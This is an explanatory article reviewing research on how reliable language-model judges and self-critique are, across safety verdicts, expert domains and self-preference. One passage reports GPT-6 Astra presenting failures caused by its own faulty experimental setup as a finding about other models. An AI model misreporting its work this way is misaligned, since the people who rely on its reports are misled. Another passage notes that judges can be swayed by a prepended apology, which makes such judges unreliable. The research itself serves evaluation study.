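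Some judges also relied on phrases that often appear in safe replies. The researchers put the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of existing replies, including a set of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails. The apology made the tweets no safer, since they still followed it. But when GPT-4 Turbo compared replies with and without the apology, the apologetic version's share of wins was 97 percentage points higher.

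The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 points, while swapping the order of the replies changed win rates by up to 29. A majority vote of three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions, reduced these effects but didn't remove them. The judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so an apology may affect current models less.

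In a later test, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated replies into five languages and checked whether six judges still gave the same safety verdicts. For Llama 3.3 70B, agreement across languages (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.79 on violence, crime and similar topics but 0.51 on a set that included financial and other regulated advice. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.75 and 0.29. Translation errors may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

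The judges also disagreed about what "safe" meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies in the second set unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give financial advice, while the other judges were far more lenient. A more capable judge couldn't resolve this disagreement, because whoever runs the chatbot has to decide whether it may give such advice.

### Harm missed and harmless text flagged

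A safety judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts with a person's on 855 pairs of replies. In each pair, an AI assistant answered once with a memory of earlier tasks and once without. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on counselling replies with those of two experts.

| Replies | Harmful replies missed | Alarms that were false |
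|---|---|---|
| Assistant without memory | 5% | 31% |
| Assistant with memory | about 1% | about 40% |
| Counselling | 5–9% | 6–21% |

These judges rarely missed anything people considered harmful, but they raised many false alarms. For the assistant with memory, Claude missed 2 harmful replies and flagged 112 harmless ones.

The counselling judge looks better in the last column largely because most of the replies in its test were harmful, so it had few chances to raise false alarms. It agreed with the experts on 78–87% of replies, but its kappa was only 0.33–0.39. Together, these figures suggest that it flagged more than half of the harmless replies. As with proofs, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms in ordinary use, where harm is much rarer. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each flag, but a service that automatically blocks flagged replies would withhold many harmless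 ones.

### Whose judgement of harm?

The error rates above treat one or two people's labels as correct, but other people might have labelled the same replies differently. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected unusually many opinions on 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After the researchers removed careless raters, each conversation had ratings from 104 Americans of various ages, genders and ethnic groups, plus a label from a safety expert.

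The expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert considered 30% unsafe, and only the majority considered the other 4% unsafe. A model that always matched the majority would therefore agree with the expert only 66% of the time and would look far too lenient. The experts also wrote rating guidelines as part of their job, so they may have applied the company's rules more strictly than other people would. A majority vote also hides disagreement among the raters. If 40 of the 104 raters consider a conversation unsafe, its majority label is still "safe".

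Some of the disagreement follows cultural lines. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) used a worldwide survey to group the countries of raters in eight safety datasets into zones with similar values. In six of the datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They estimate that roughly 10% of the items could wrongly pass as safe if the raters didn't include enough people from the cultures most likely to object.

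Culture still only weakly predicts any one person's opinion. Cultural zones explained only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, roughly as much as the demographic categories did. This may be one reason why language models couldn't reliably stand in for raters from particular cultures in Saakyan and colleagues' study. The models were more useful for finding items on which cultures were likely to disagree, so that people could review them.

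A harm rating can also depend on whom the rater has in mind. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that people rated the harm of AI-generated images differently for themselves and for others, and that the size of this difference varied between demographic groups. A judge asked only "Is this harmful?" has to guess whose harm to rate.

### Self-critique against written principles

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to be less harmful without having humans label which replies are harmful. They gave a model requests designed to draw out harmful replies, then asked it to critique each reply against a written principle and rewrite it. After one or more rounds of this, they trained the model on the rewritten replies. In a second stage, a model used the principles to choose the less harmful of two replies, and these choices replaced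 human preferences about harm in further training.

Rewriting a harmful reply can be easy. If a model has explained how to break into a neighbour's wifi, the new version can decline and suggest asking the neighbour for the password. The model doesn't need to work out which sentence was most harmful or how serious the harm was. The Anthropic researchers noted that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the rewritten replies were generally less harmful.

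Similarly, in *CRITICEVAL*, harmlessness had the highest average score for correction of the five subjective tasks, but the second-lowest score for choosing the better of two answers.

A model has to notice harm in a reply before it can fix it, and the harm may be subtle. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to fill in blanks in sentences about social groups, including Indian castes. The models refused 8.7% of the prompts that linked a caste to a negative quality such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive quality such as "pure". Calling only the highest caste pure supports the same hierarchy as calling a low caste polluted, but a critic that looks for insults could easily miss the harm. The study tested how models complete sentences, so it doesn't show how often they would miss such harm when critiquing a reply.

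Even when a model notices a possible harm, a principle such as "avoid harm" may not determine how it should respond. Suppose someone who claims to be a nurse asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A clear answer could help a nurse prevent an overdose or help someone else plan one, so the principle supports both answering and refusing. A more detailed policy could settle the matter, but its writer has to decide how much risk to accept to help nurses.

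## How much does a critic need to know about the subject?

Even with a clear policy or marking scheme, a critic may not know enough about the subject to tell whether an answer is right. For example, Abigail leases telephones for her business for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. IFRS 16, an international accounting standard, lets a business spread the cost of a low-value lease evenly over its term. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense for 2023 is $7,875. A critic that doesn't know the rule could easily approve an answer of $3,000, the amount she paid that year.

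### Judging questions that the judge couldn't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used questions like this one to test whether judges are reliable only on questions they could answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and three people marked each answer, failing it if any part was wrong.

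Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, they had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The table shows how closely four of the five agreed with the human marks, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Had the judge answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
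| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | -0.08 | -0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had itself answered incorrectly. Those questions are probably harder in general, and wrong answers to them may be harder to spot. But GPT-4o reached 0.83 on them once it had an expert's answer, so its main problem was not knowing the right answer.

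Still, a critic can sometimes judge answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. Llama's 0.39 is well above chance. Someone who can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution contradicts itself or that its figures don't add up. Being able to answer a question also doesn't guarantee reliable judgment. When GPT-4o marked single answers as right or wrong, its kappa was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly. Some of its own correct answers may have been lucky, or it may have been more lenient than the human markers.

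In mathematics, *From Calculation to Adjudication* reports that solutions to difficult problems are harder to judge. Judges also tended to favour answers from stronger models even when those answers were wrong. A judge that can't work out the answer may be relying on how competent a solution looks.

Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helped when that answer was right and usually hurt when it was wrong. This limits a method from the original MT-Bench study, where GPT-4 made fewer mistakes judging mathematics after seeing its own solutions. MT-Bench also supplies 40 reference answers by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions, but Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

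A judge may mark answers against its own mistaken belief even when nobody writes that belief down. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a judge checked short answers to factual questions. It flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong when it could see the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers suggest that seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and reject anything different. This explanation is uncertain because the instructions also differed.

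Whether a reference is right matters much more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges in *No Free Labels* had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given experts' references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which people had confirmed. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with an expert's answer altered to include a mistake. People can therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing their own, but an unchecked reference can be worse than none.

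### When a reference can replace knowledge

A judge that is given the correct answer of $7,875 can reject $3,000 without knowing any accounting. Reference answers help human raters in the same way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, two raters had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, and the researchers note that the rating didn't require specialised legal expertise. A model judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, sometimes because the answer was correct but not very specific.

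References are less useful when a question has many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak compared short factual questions, which have one right answer, with news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Each item was a whole answer to a question or a single sentence from a summary.

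| What the judge could consult | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a source nor a reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| The source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| A correct reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On the factual questions, a reference answer helped the judge most, though partly for the trivial reason that a correct answer repeats it. On the summaries, a reference summary didn't help by itself, and adding one to the article made the judge worse. The judge flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it had both.

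This probably happened because the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. If the reference summary of an article about a factory closure gives the date but not the number of jobs lost, a true sentence about the jobs can look made up. The summary results come from one judge and one collection of articles, but repeated runs of the two conditions with a reference gave almost the same figures.

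A judge with a reference answer needs almost no knowledge of mathematics if it only has to compare final answers. It needs more to check a proof, because a valid proof can take a different route from the reference. Two good business plans may have almost nothing in common, so the judge has to know enough about business to tell a legitimate difference from a mistake, which is the knowledge the reference was supposed to replace. So although GPT-4-turbo graded critiques much better with references in *CRITICEVAL*, the benefit may not be as large for every kind of task.

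### Judges and health specialists

In one study, GPT-4 agreed with health specialists less often than they agreed with one another. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 requests for advice on diet and 25 on mental health. GPT-4 and ten specialists in the relevant field, either dietitians or clinical psychologists, chose the better of two replies to each request. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the dietitians agreed among themselves 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with each group by 4 percentage points, which may be only one request in each set of 25.

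The real gap may be larger. GPT-4's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests the researchers combined the ten specialists' choices into one verdict per request. As with averaged scores, another specialist would probably have agreed with a combined verdict more than 75% of the time.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives judges the narrower task of deciding whether a reply to a health question meets a specific criterion, such as telling the user when to seek emergency care. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1's judgments, compared with physicians', scored 0.709 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, repeated the test and got 0.707.

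Physicians don't always agree on these criteria either. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, includes a check on 52 of the original cases. The model graders scored 0.667–0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. On the Japanese material, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items, with a kappa of 0.51. The graders therefore seem fairly close to matching the physicians' agreement with one another, but partly because the physicians often disagree.

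Adding more judges may not close the remaining gap, because a vote can't supply a fact that all the judges lack. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge made 92 errors on HealthBench. Three other models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if the models erred independently. However, some of these shared errors may be sensible verdicts on items with doubtful human labels.

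### Judges of professional work and research

Professional work often takes a long time to assess. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. An automated grader trained to make similar comparisons agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

A judge with more guidance did better in *VADE* (2026), which covers tasks in finance and law. The judge and two specialist reviewers had the same evidence, reference analysis and list of required items. They agreed on 96.7% of the 632 items but on 81.7% of the 60 whole answers. Each answer had about ten items and passed only if it met all of them, so one disagreement could change the verdict.

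The strongest model judges now appear to be close to experts at judging research ideas. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to score 72 ideas for AI research on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. Of five model judges, Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest correlation with the experts, at 0.43, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest, at 0.59. Agreement with the experts rose with the model's general ability.

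Whether GPT-6 Astra has reached the human level depends on how the researchers combined the experts' scores. If 0.59 is the model's average correlation with individual experts, it did about as well as another expert would. If 0.59 is its correlation with the average of all three experts' scores, it fell short, because another expert would reach about 0.68 by the formulas given earlier.

GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' agreement on every quality except soundness, which measures whether the reasoning behind an idea holds up. Soundness arguably requires the most knowledge of the subject, and the experts also agreed on it least. Model judges' soundness scores may partly reflect how detailed a write-up is. When a model lengthened the write-ups of one set of ideas without changing the core ideas, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5.

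*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with people on longer research reports, which an AI system had written after running small experiments. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant backgrounds took part, and five of them compared the reports in each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

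Ten pairs are too few to show that the model is a better judge than a person. The 95% range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%, which includes 58%. GPT-5.5 also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, but someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about once in 18 attempts. A judge that always sided with the majority would have matched individual participants only 72–78% of the time, so 68% was close to the highest possible score. More importantly, the participants agreed with each other only slightly more often than coin flips would, so matching them is weak evidence that a judge can tell which report is better.

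Small studies like these can show that a judge is better than guessing, but they can't reliably detect differences of a few points. With 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 on a single quality would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.72. Measuring an agreement rate of 66% to within five percentage points takes about 345 independent comparisons.

Some tests are even easier to pass with less data. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a sensible basic design, in which three senior physicians mark the same 159 items and the researchers compare each physician with the other two. But the automatic grader can pass if the 95% range around its score includes the physicians' average. A smaller sample would widen that range, so a poor grader would be more likely to pass.

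Experts are also limited in what they can know about research ideas. Nobody carried out the ideas in *InsightPro*, so the experts were predicting which were promising. A judge could agree with them perfectly and still be wrong about which ideas would work.

### Facts, professional standards and the client's needs

The specialists in Szymanski and colleagues' study explained their choices, and their comments help to distinguish three kinds of knowledge that a judge may lack. One dietitian objected to the factual claim that carbohydrates raise a certain risk, because carbohydrates alone don't necessarily raise it.

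A psychologist objected to a reply that used a few vague symptoms to tell the user what condition they probably had. A responsible psychologist wouldn't suggest a diagnosis on so little evidence, even though the symptoms may well fit that condition and the reply could be accurate.

Another psychologist preferred a short reply because the client might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry. GPT-4 often chose the more detailed reply.

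The researchers also asked narrower questions that roughly match these three kinds of knowledge. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the specialists.

| Question about the replies | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | 56% | 80% |
| Which better meets professional standards? | 80% | 64% |
| Which suits the individual better? | 56% | 67% |

The figures follow no consistent order. Each comes from only about ten requests, so it could easily be 20 or 30 points too high or too low. Other evidence gives a better idea of which kinds of knowledge stronger models supply.

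Stronger models know more facts. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions in *No Free Labels* correctly, while the much smaller Gemma 2 2B answered 35.0%. The leading models of 2026 would probably answer more of these questions correctly and so judge more of them well, but they may still judge poorly on questions they can't answer.

Stronger models probably also know more written professional standards, but they have to apply the right ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, treats failure to follow local guidelines or regulations as a separate type of fault. A judge could know the American guideline well but wrongly apply it to a patient in China. Including the local guideline in the judge's instructions would help.

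Standards that depend on professional judgement are harder to write down. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a model's marks for a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of the expert committee. Experts may also disagree about the standard, as the Thai bar examiners did.

Knowledge of a client's needs is the hardest kind to replace with general ability, because the critic may never have seen the relevant information. In an example from Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, a user asked how much it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had three relevant passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

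A more expensive judge doesn't make up for missing information. The researchers asked three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, whether claims were consistent with a document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Similarly, no judge can take a client's budget or allergies into account unless someone mentions them.

A stronger model might be better at guessing unstated needs from hints. But Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the models in *GDPval* seemed weaker in occupations that involve working out what a client wants, though that finding is about doing the work, not judging it. A human adviser would usually ask the client, but the judges in these tests couldn't ask anything.

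## Why do models miss their own mistakes?

A model that checks its own answer usually knows no more than it did when it wrote the answer. If it doesn't know the accounting rule for low-value leases, it might wrongly give Abigail's telephone expense as $3,000 and then approve that figure. This is a shared error, because the same gap in knowledge causes the mistake and hides it. A model may also favour an answer because the answer is its own, which researchers call self-preference.

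A judge may approve its own wrong answer for either reason. Researchers can separate the two by showing the judge another model's answer with the same mistake. Suppose a judge approves the $3,000 answer 60% of the time when it wrote the answer and 50% of the time when another model did. The difference of 10 percentage points is self-preference, and the other 50 points don't depend on who wrote the answer. A developer can avoid self-preference by using a different judge of similar ability, but only a judge that knows the rule will catch a shared error.

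A model may also know enough to catch a mistake and simply never go back to look for it.

### Slips and false beliefs

In 2023, Luo and colleagues had PaLM-2 models of five sizes judge their own answers. On school mathematics, larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models of every size did about as well as guessing.

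The researchers suggest that models make different kinds of mistake in school mathematics and on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers in school mathematics are mostly slips, such as forgetting to count a free pack of razors, which a model can catch by working through the problem again. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA mostly come from false beliefs, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and checking the answer again doesn't change those beliefs.

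Code doesn't fit this explanation so well. Many bugs are slips, but models of every size were poor at judging their own programs. The critics couldn't run the code, and Luo and colleagues note that even expert programmers often struggle to judge a program without running it. They had also chosen wrong programs that passed most of their tests, so the bugs were probably hard to spot. On the main benchmark, which uses answers from the larger models, PaLM-2-L judged only 54.14% of programs correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Self-critique therefore worked to some extent on mathematics but hardly at all on code.

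Even in mathematics, models gained little accuracy by checking their own answers. The researchers had three models answer each question 64 times, discard the answers they judged wrong, and take the most common of the rest. The models checked their answers only on questions where those answers varied a lot. Compared with taking the most common answer without checking, this raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT, from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. Voting alone had probably removed many careless mistakes already, since they are unlikely to produce the same wrong number repeatedly.

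### Correcting answers with the model's own feedback

In work first released in 2023, Jie Huang and others found that models gave worse feedback on their own answers when they had no outside information about which answers were right (cited in Tsui, 2025, *Self-Correction Bench*). In later studies, Gladys Tyen, Ryo Kamoi and others attributed this to models' difficulty detecting and locating errors.

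Models can correct themselves much more easily when they are told which answers are wrong, partly because they can then leave the right ones alone. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. It then reviews all its answers, fixes 5 wrong ones and changes 6 right ones to wrong, which leaves it with 79. If someone had told it which 20 were wrong, it could have fixed the same 5 without changing any right answers and finished with 85. An experiment that supplies this information can therefore make self-correction look successful when it would fail in ordinary use.

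*CRITICEVAL* compared corrections made with three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Subjective tasks (mark out of 10) | Mathematics and code (share that pass) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 14.44% |
| The model's own | 5.48 | 13.01% |
| Human-checked | 7.12 | 43.66% |

A model's own feedback helped a little on the subjective tasks, but on mathematics and code it did slightly worse than no feedback. This goes against the common claim that model critiques are more reliable on mathematics and code. If that were true, the feedback should have helped most there.

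Both differences are small, though. GPT-4 may have given rewrites on the subjective tasks higher scores for being fuller or better organised, even if the original flaw remained, and test suites don't measure those qualities. The mathematics and code questions were also unusually hard for many of the critics.

Each model in this test used its own feedback to correct answers from a pool of models, so most of the mistakes were not its own. Favouritism towards its own answers therefore can't explain much of the result. More likely, the models couldn't find the flaws in anyone's answers. A model that writes both the feedback and the correction is also unlikely to notice that the feedback is wrong.

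Feedback from a different model helped more than self-critique only if that model was a better critic. On mathematics and code, Llama2-70B-Chat corrected only 5% of answers with its own feedback but 12% with feedback from InternLM2-20B-Chat, which writes better critiques. InternLM2 corrected 10% with its own feedback, 7% with Llama's weaker feedback and about 50% with human-checked feedback.

Even with human-checked feedback, the average model fixed fewer than half of the mathematics and code answers. Some of the difficulty is therefore in making the correction, and a better critique wouldn't remove it.

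### The same mistake in the user's message

To test whether models miss mistakes that they have the knowledge to catch, Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the user adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's reply already says that the answer is 3, and the model can continue from there. One model corrected the user, but when the mistake was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it.

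Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 20% of the time after a mistake in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%.

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The mistakes ranged from trivial ones like 1 + 1 = 3 to errors that language models had actually made on harder problems. The average was similar, at 62.8%, on tasks outside mathematics such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects.

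Shared errors can't explain this gap, because the models could correct the same mistakes when the user made them. Self-preference is also a weak explanation, since the models didn't write the mistakes that Tsui put into their replies. Part of the gap may arise because a reply that already contains an answer can look finished, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from the effect of whose turn it is.

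Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models evidently could correct many of these mistakes but didn't start doing so on their own.

Models may miss their own mistakes because of their training data. People who write example answers for chatbots usually don't stop halfway to say that the last line was wrong. Tsui counted words and phrases such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in several collections of training examples. In collections typical of chat models, the median example contained none. In two collections of reasoning by models trained to reason at length, the medians were 30 and 170.

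Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections reduced its blind spot on school mathematics from 97.1% to 34.7%. This was mainly because the model got better at correcting itself, not because it got worse at correcting users, which would also shrink the blind spot. It recovered from 36% of the mistakes in its own replies after training, compared with at most 3% before, judging by the 97.1% figure. More than 98% of the training examples weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of rechecking rather than new mathematics.

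### Have reasoning models solved the problem?

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after a mistake in their own reply. Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off, but for Phi-4 and DeepSeek, the last column shows a related model trained to reason.

| Model | No reasoning | No reasoning, with "Wait" added | Reasoning |
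|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The same Qwen3 model succeeded or failed depending on whether reasoning was switched on. Seeing a model fix its mistakes with reasoning on therefore doesn't show that it will fix them with reasoning off.

However, the experimenter inserted most of these mistakes, and the models might never have made them. Models have more trouble catching mistakes they make themselves. Tsui also collected real mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as if they came from the user. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and some of these catches may have been lucky second attempts.

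Many of the remaining mistakes were probably shared errors, though a model may also go along with a user's mistake that it could have corrected. Shared errors would also help explain why, in the tests by Lu and colleagues described earlier, reasoning models gained so little from checking their own answers again.

Models can also fail to recover when something outside them signals a problem. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that call other programs, for example to look up data. A model might choose the wrong program, invent one or leave out a required detail, and it then sees the response. On four existing benchmarks, GPT-4o's recovery rate ranged from 17% to 54%, and those of three other models ranged from 6% to 51%. When the researchers planted errors and asked GPT-4o whether the last step was wrong, it scored about 79% on detection. The two results aren't directly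 comparable because the errors differed, but they fit the idea that models often fail to check unless prompted.

Much newer models still miss some of their own mistakes in open-ended work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and missed that its own setup had caused them.

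Confirming that mistake doesn't require specialist taste, but catching it requires asking why the answers are missing, and there was no failed test or answer key to prompt that question. The example also doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have spotted the same problem in someone else's experiment. It may have missed the problem because it would make the same error when reviewing anyone's work, or because it didn't go back and check its own.

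### When favouring one's own answer is justified

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks with definite answers to separate this justified preference from bias. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and code. The analysis looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

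Models that were better at a task were generally also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, it was right to do so 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

These two figures are compatible because the model's own answer was rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and it always chooses its own answer in those. In the other four pairs, it chooses its own answer about 86% of the time, which adds roughly three mistakes. About 97% of its votes for itself are then correct, even though it rarely chooses the other answer when its own is wrong. A model could get a similar figure by voting for itself every time without reading either answer.

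Chen and colleagues call a model's preference for its own wrong answer harmful self-preference, but this isn't necessarily favouritism. The model may choose the answer because it repeats the error that produced it, and it might choose the same wrong answer from another model just as readily.

### How much of it is favouritism?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which a judge model had given the worse of two answers, and replaced its answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. If the judge favours its own work, it should vote for its own bad answer more often than for the other model's.

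Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. The other 89.6% also appeared when the judge had written neither answer.

The replacement answer was usually wrong too, but it could differ from the judge's wrong answer. A judge might therefore choose its own answer because it still held the false belief behind it, and the main test would count this as self-preference. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

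The table averages their results over the judges tested on each task. The middle column is the probability that a judge gave to its own worse answer. The last column is how much higher that probability was than for another model's worse answer.

| Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39% | 2 points |
| Code | 33% | 4 points |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 49% | 7 points |
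| Reading comprehension | 33% | -3 points |
| Translation | 32% | 5 points |
| General instructions | 38% | 7 points |
| Truthfulness | 35% | 11 points |
| News summaries | 48% | -21 points |

Mathematics has one of the smallest effects, which gives some support to the idea that judges are fairer when an answer is clearly right or wrong. But the knowledge questions also have definite answers, and their effect was as large as that for general instructions and larger than that for translation. The comparison between tasks is rough because the judges differed between tasks, and because the researchers relied on three other language models to decide which answer was worse on translation, general instructions and truthfulness.

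A 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models favoured their own news summaries, and that the models best at recognising their own writing favoured it most. Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo as judges, and used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. Both judges were much less likely to choose the worse summary when it was their own than when another model had written it. The apparent favouritism in the original study may therefore have come from the difficulty of telling good summaries from bad ones, though GPT-5 can also misjudge them.

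### Are stronger models more biased?

Some larger models had more self-preference left after the correction. For Qwen2.5-72B, the excess was 20 points in mathematics and 19 on the knowledge questions, compared with -2 and 3 for the 3-billion-parameter version. The larger model's mathematics figure is based on only 20 wrong answers, because it made few mistakes. Size doesn't fully explain the excess, which for Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points on the knowledge questions but -4 in mathematics.

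Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. A stronger model still usually does less damage when judging its own work, because it has fewer wrong answers to approve. But its approval is less informative about the answers that are wrong, which are the ones a user most needs it to catch.

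Reasoning before the verdict may help. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step, and models trained to reason at length chose them least often. The improvement was greater on mathematics and code than on the knowledge questions, which again makes sense if reasoning helps with slips more than with missing facts. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction, step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects in ordinary models and seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models. They didn't test models trained to reason at length in that experiment, so those may still be less biased.

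Even leading models leave many flaws in professional work for a critic to catch. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own tasks and found that none met the standard the group expects of employees. In the earlier round of tests, Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where a human designer made a clear one. If a model can't tell when a chart has too much on it, it may make a cluttered chart and then see little wrong with it. The same error would then affect both its work and its criticism. Asking the model to judge an equally cluttered chart by someone else would help show whether it also favours its own work.

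## Can judging open-ended work be made more like checking code?

In much recent work on judges, researchers write a rubric of short true-or-false statements, and the judge checks them one at a time instead of deciding whether the work is good overall. The approach relies on specific questions exposing flaws that a general one misses. For example, a judge that finds nothing wrong with a cluttered chart might still detect that two labels overlap if asked about the labels. The rubric is a bit like a set of software tests, and like them it can only catch problems its author thought of.

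### A rubric for a dinner note

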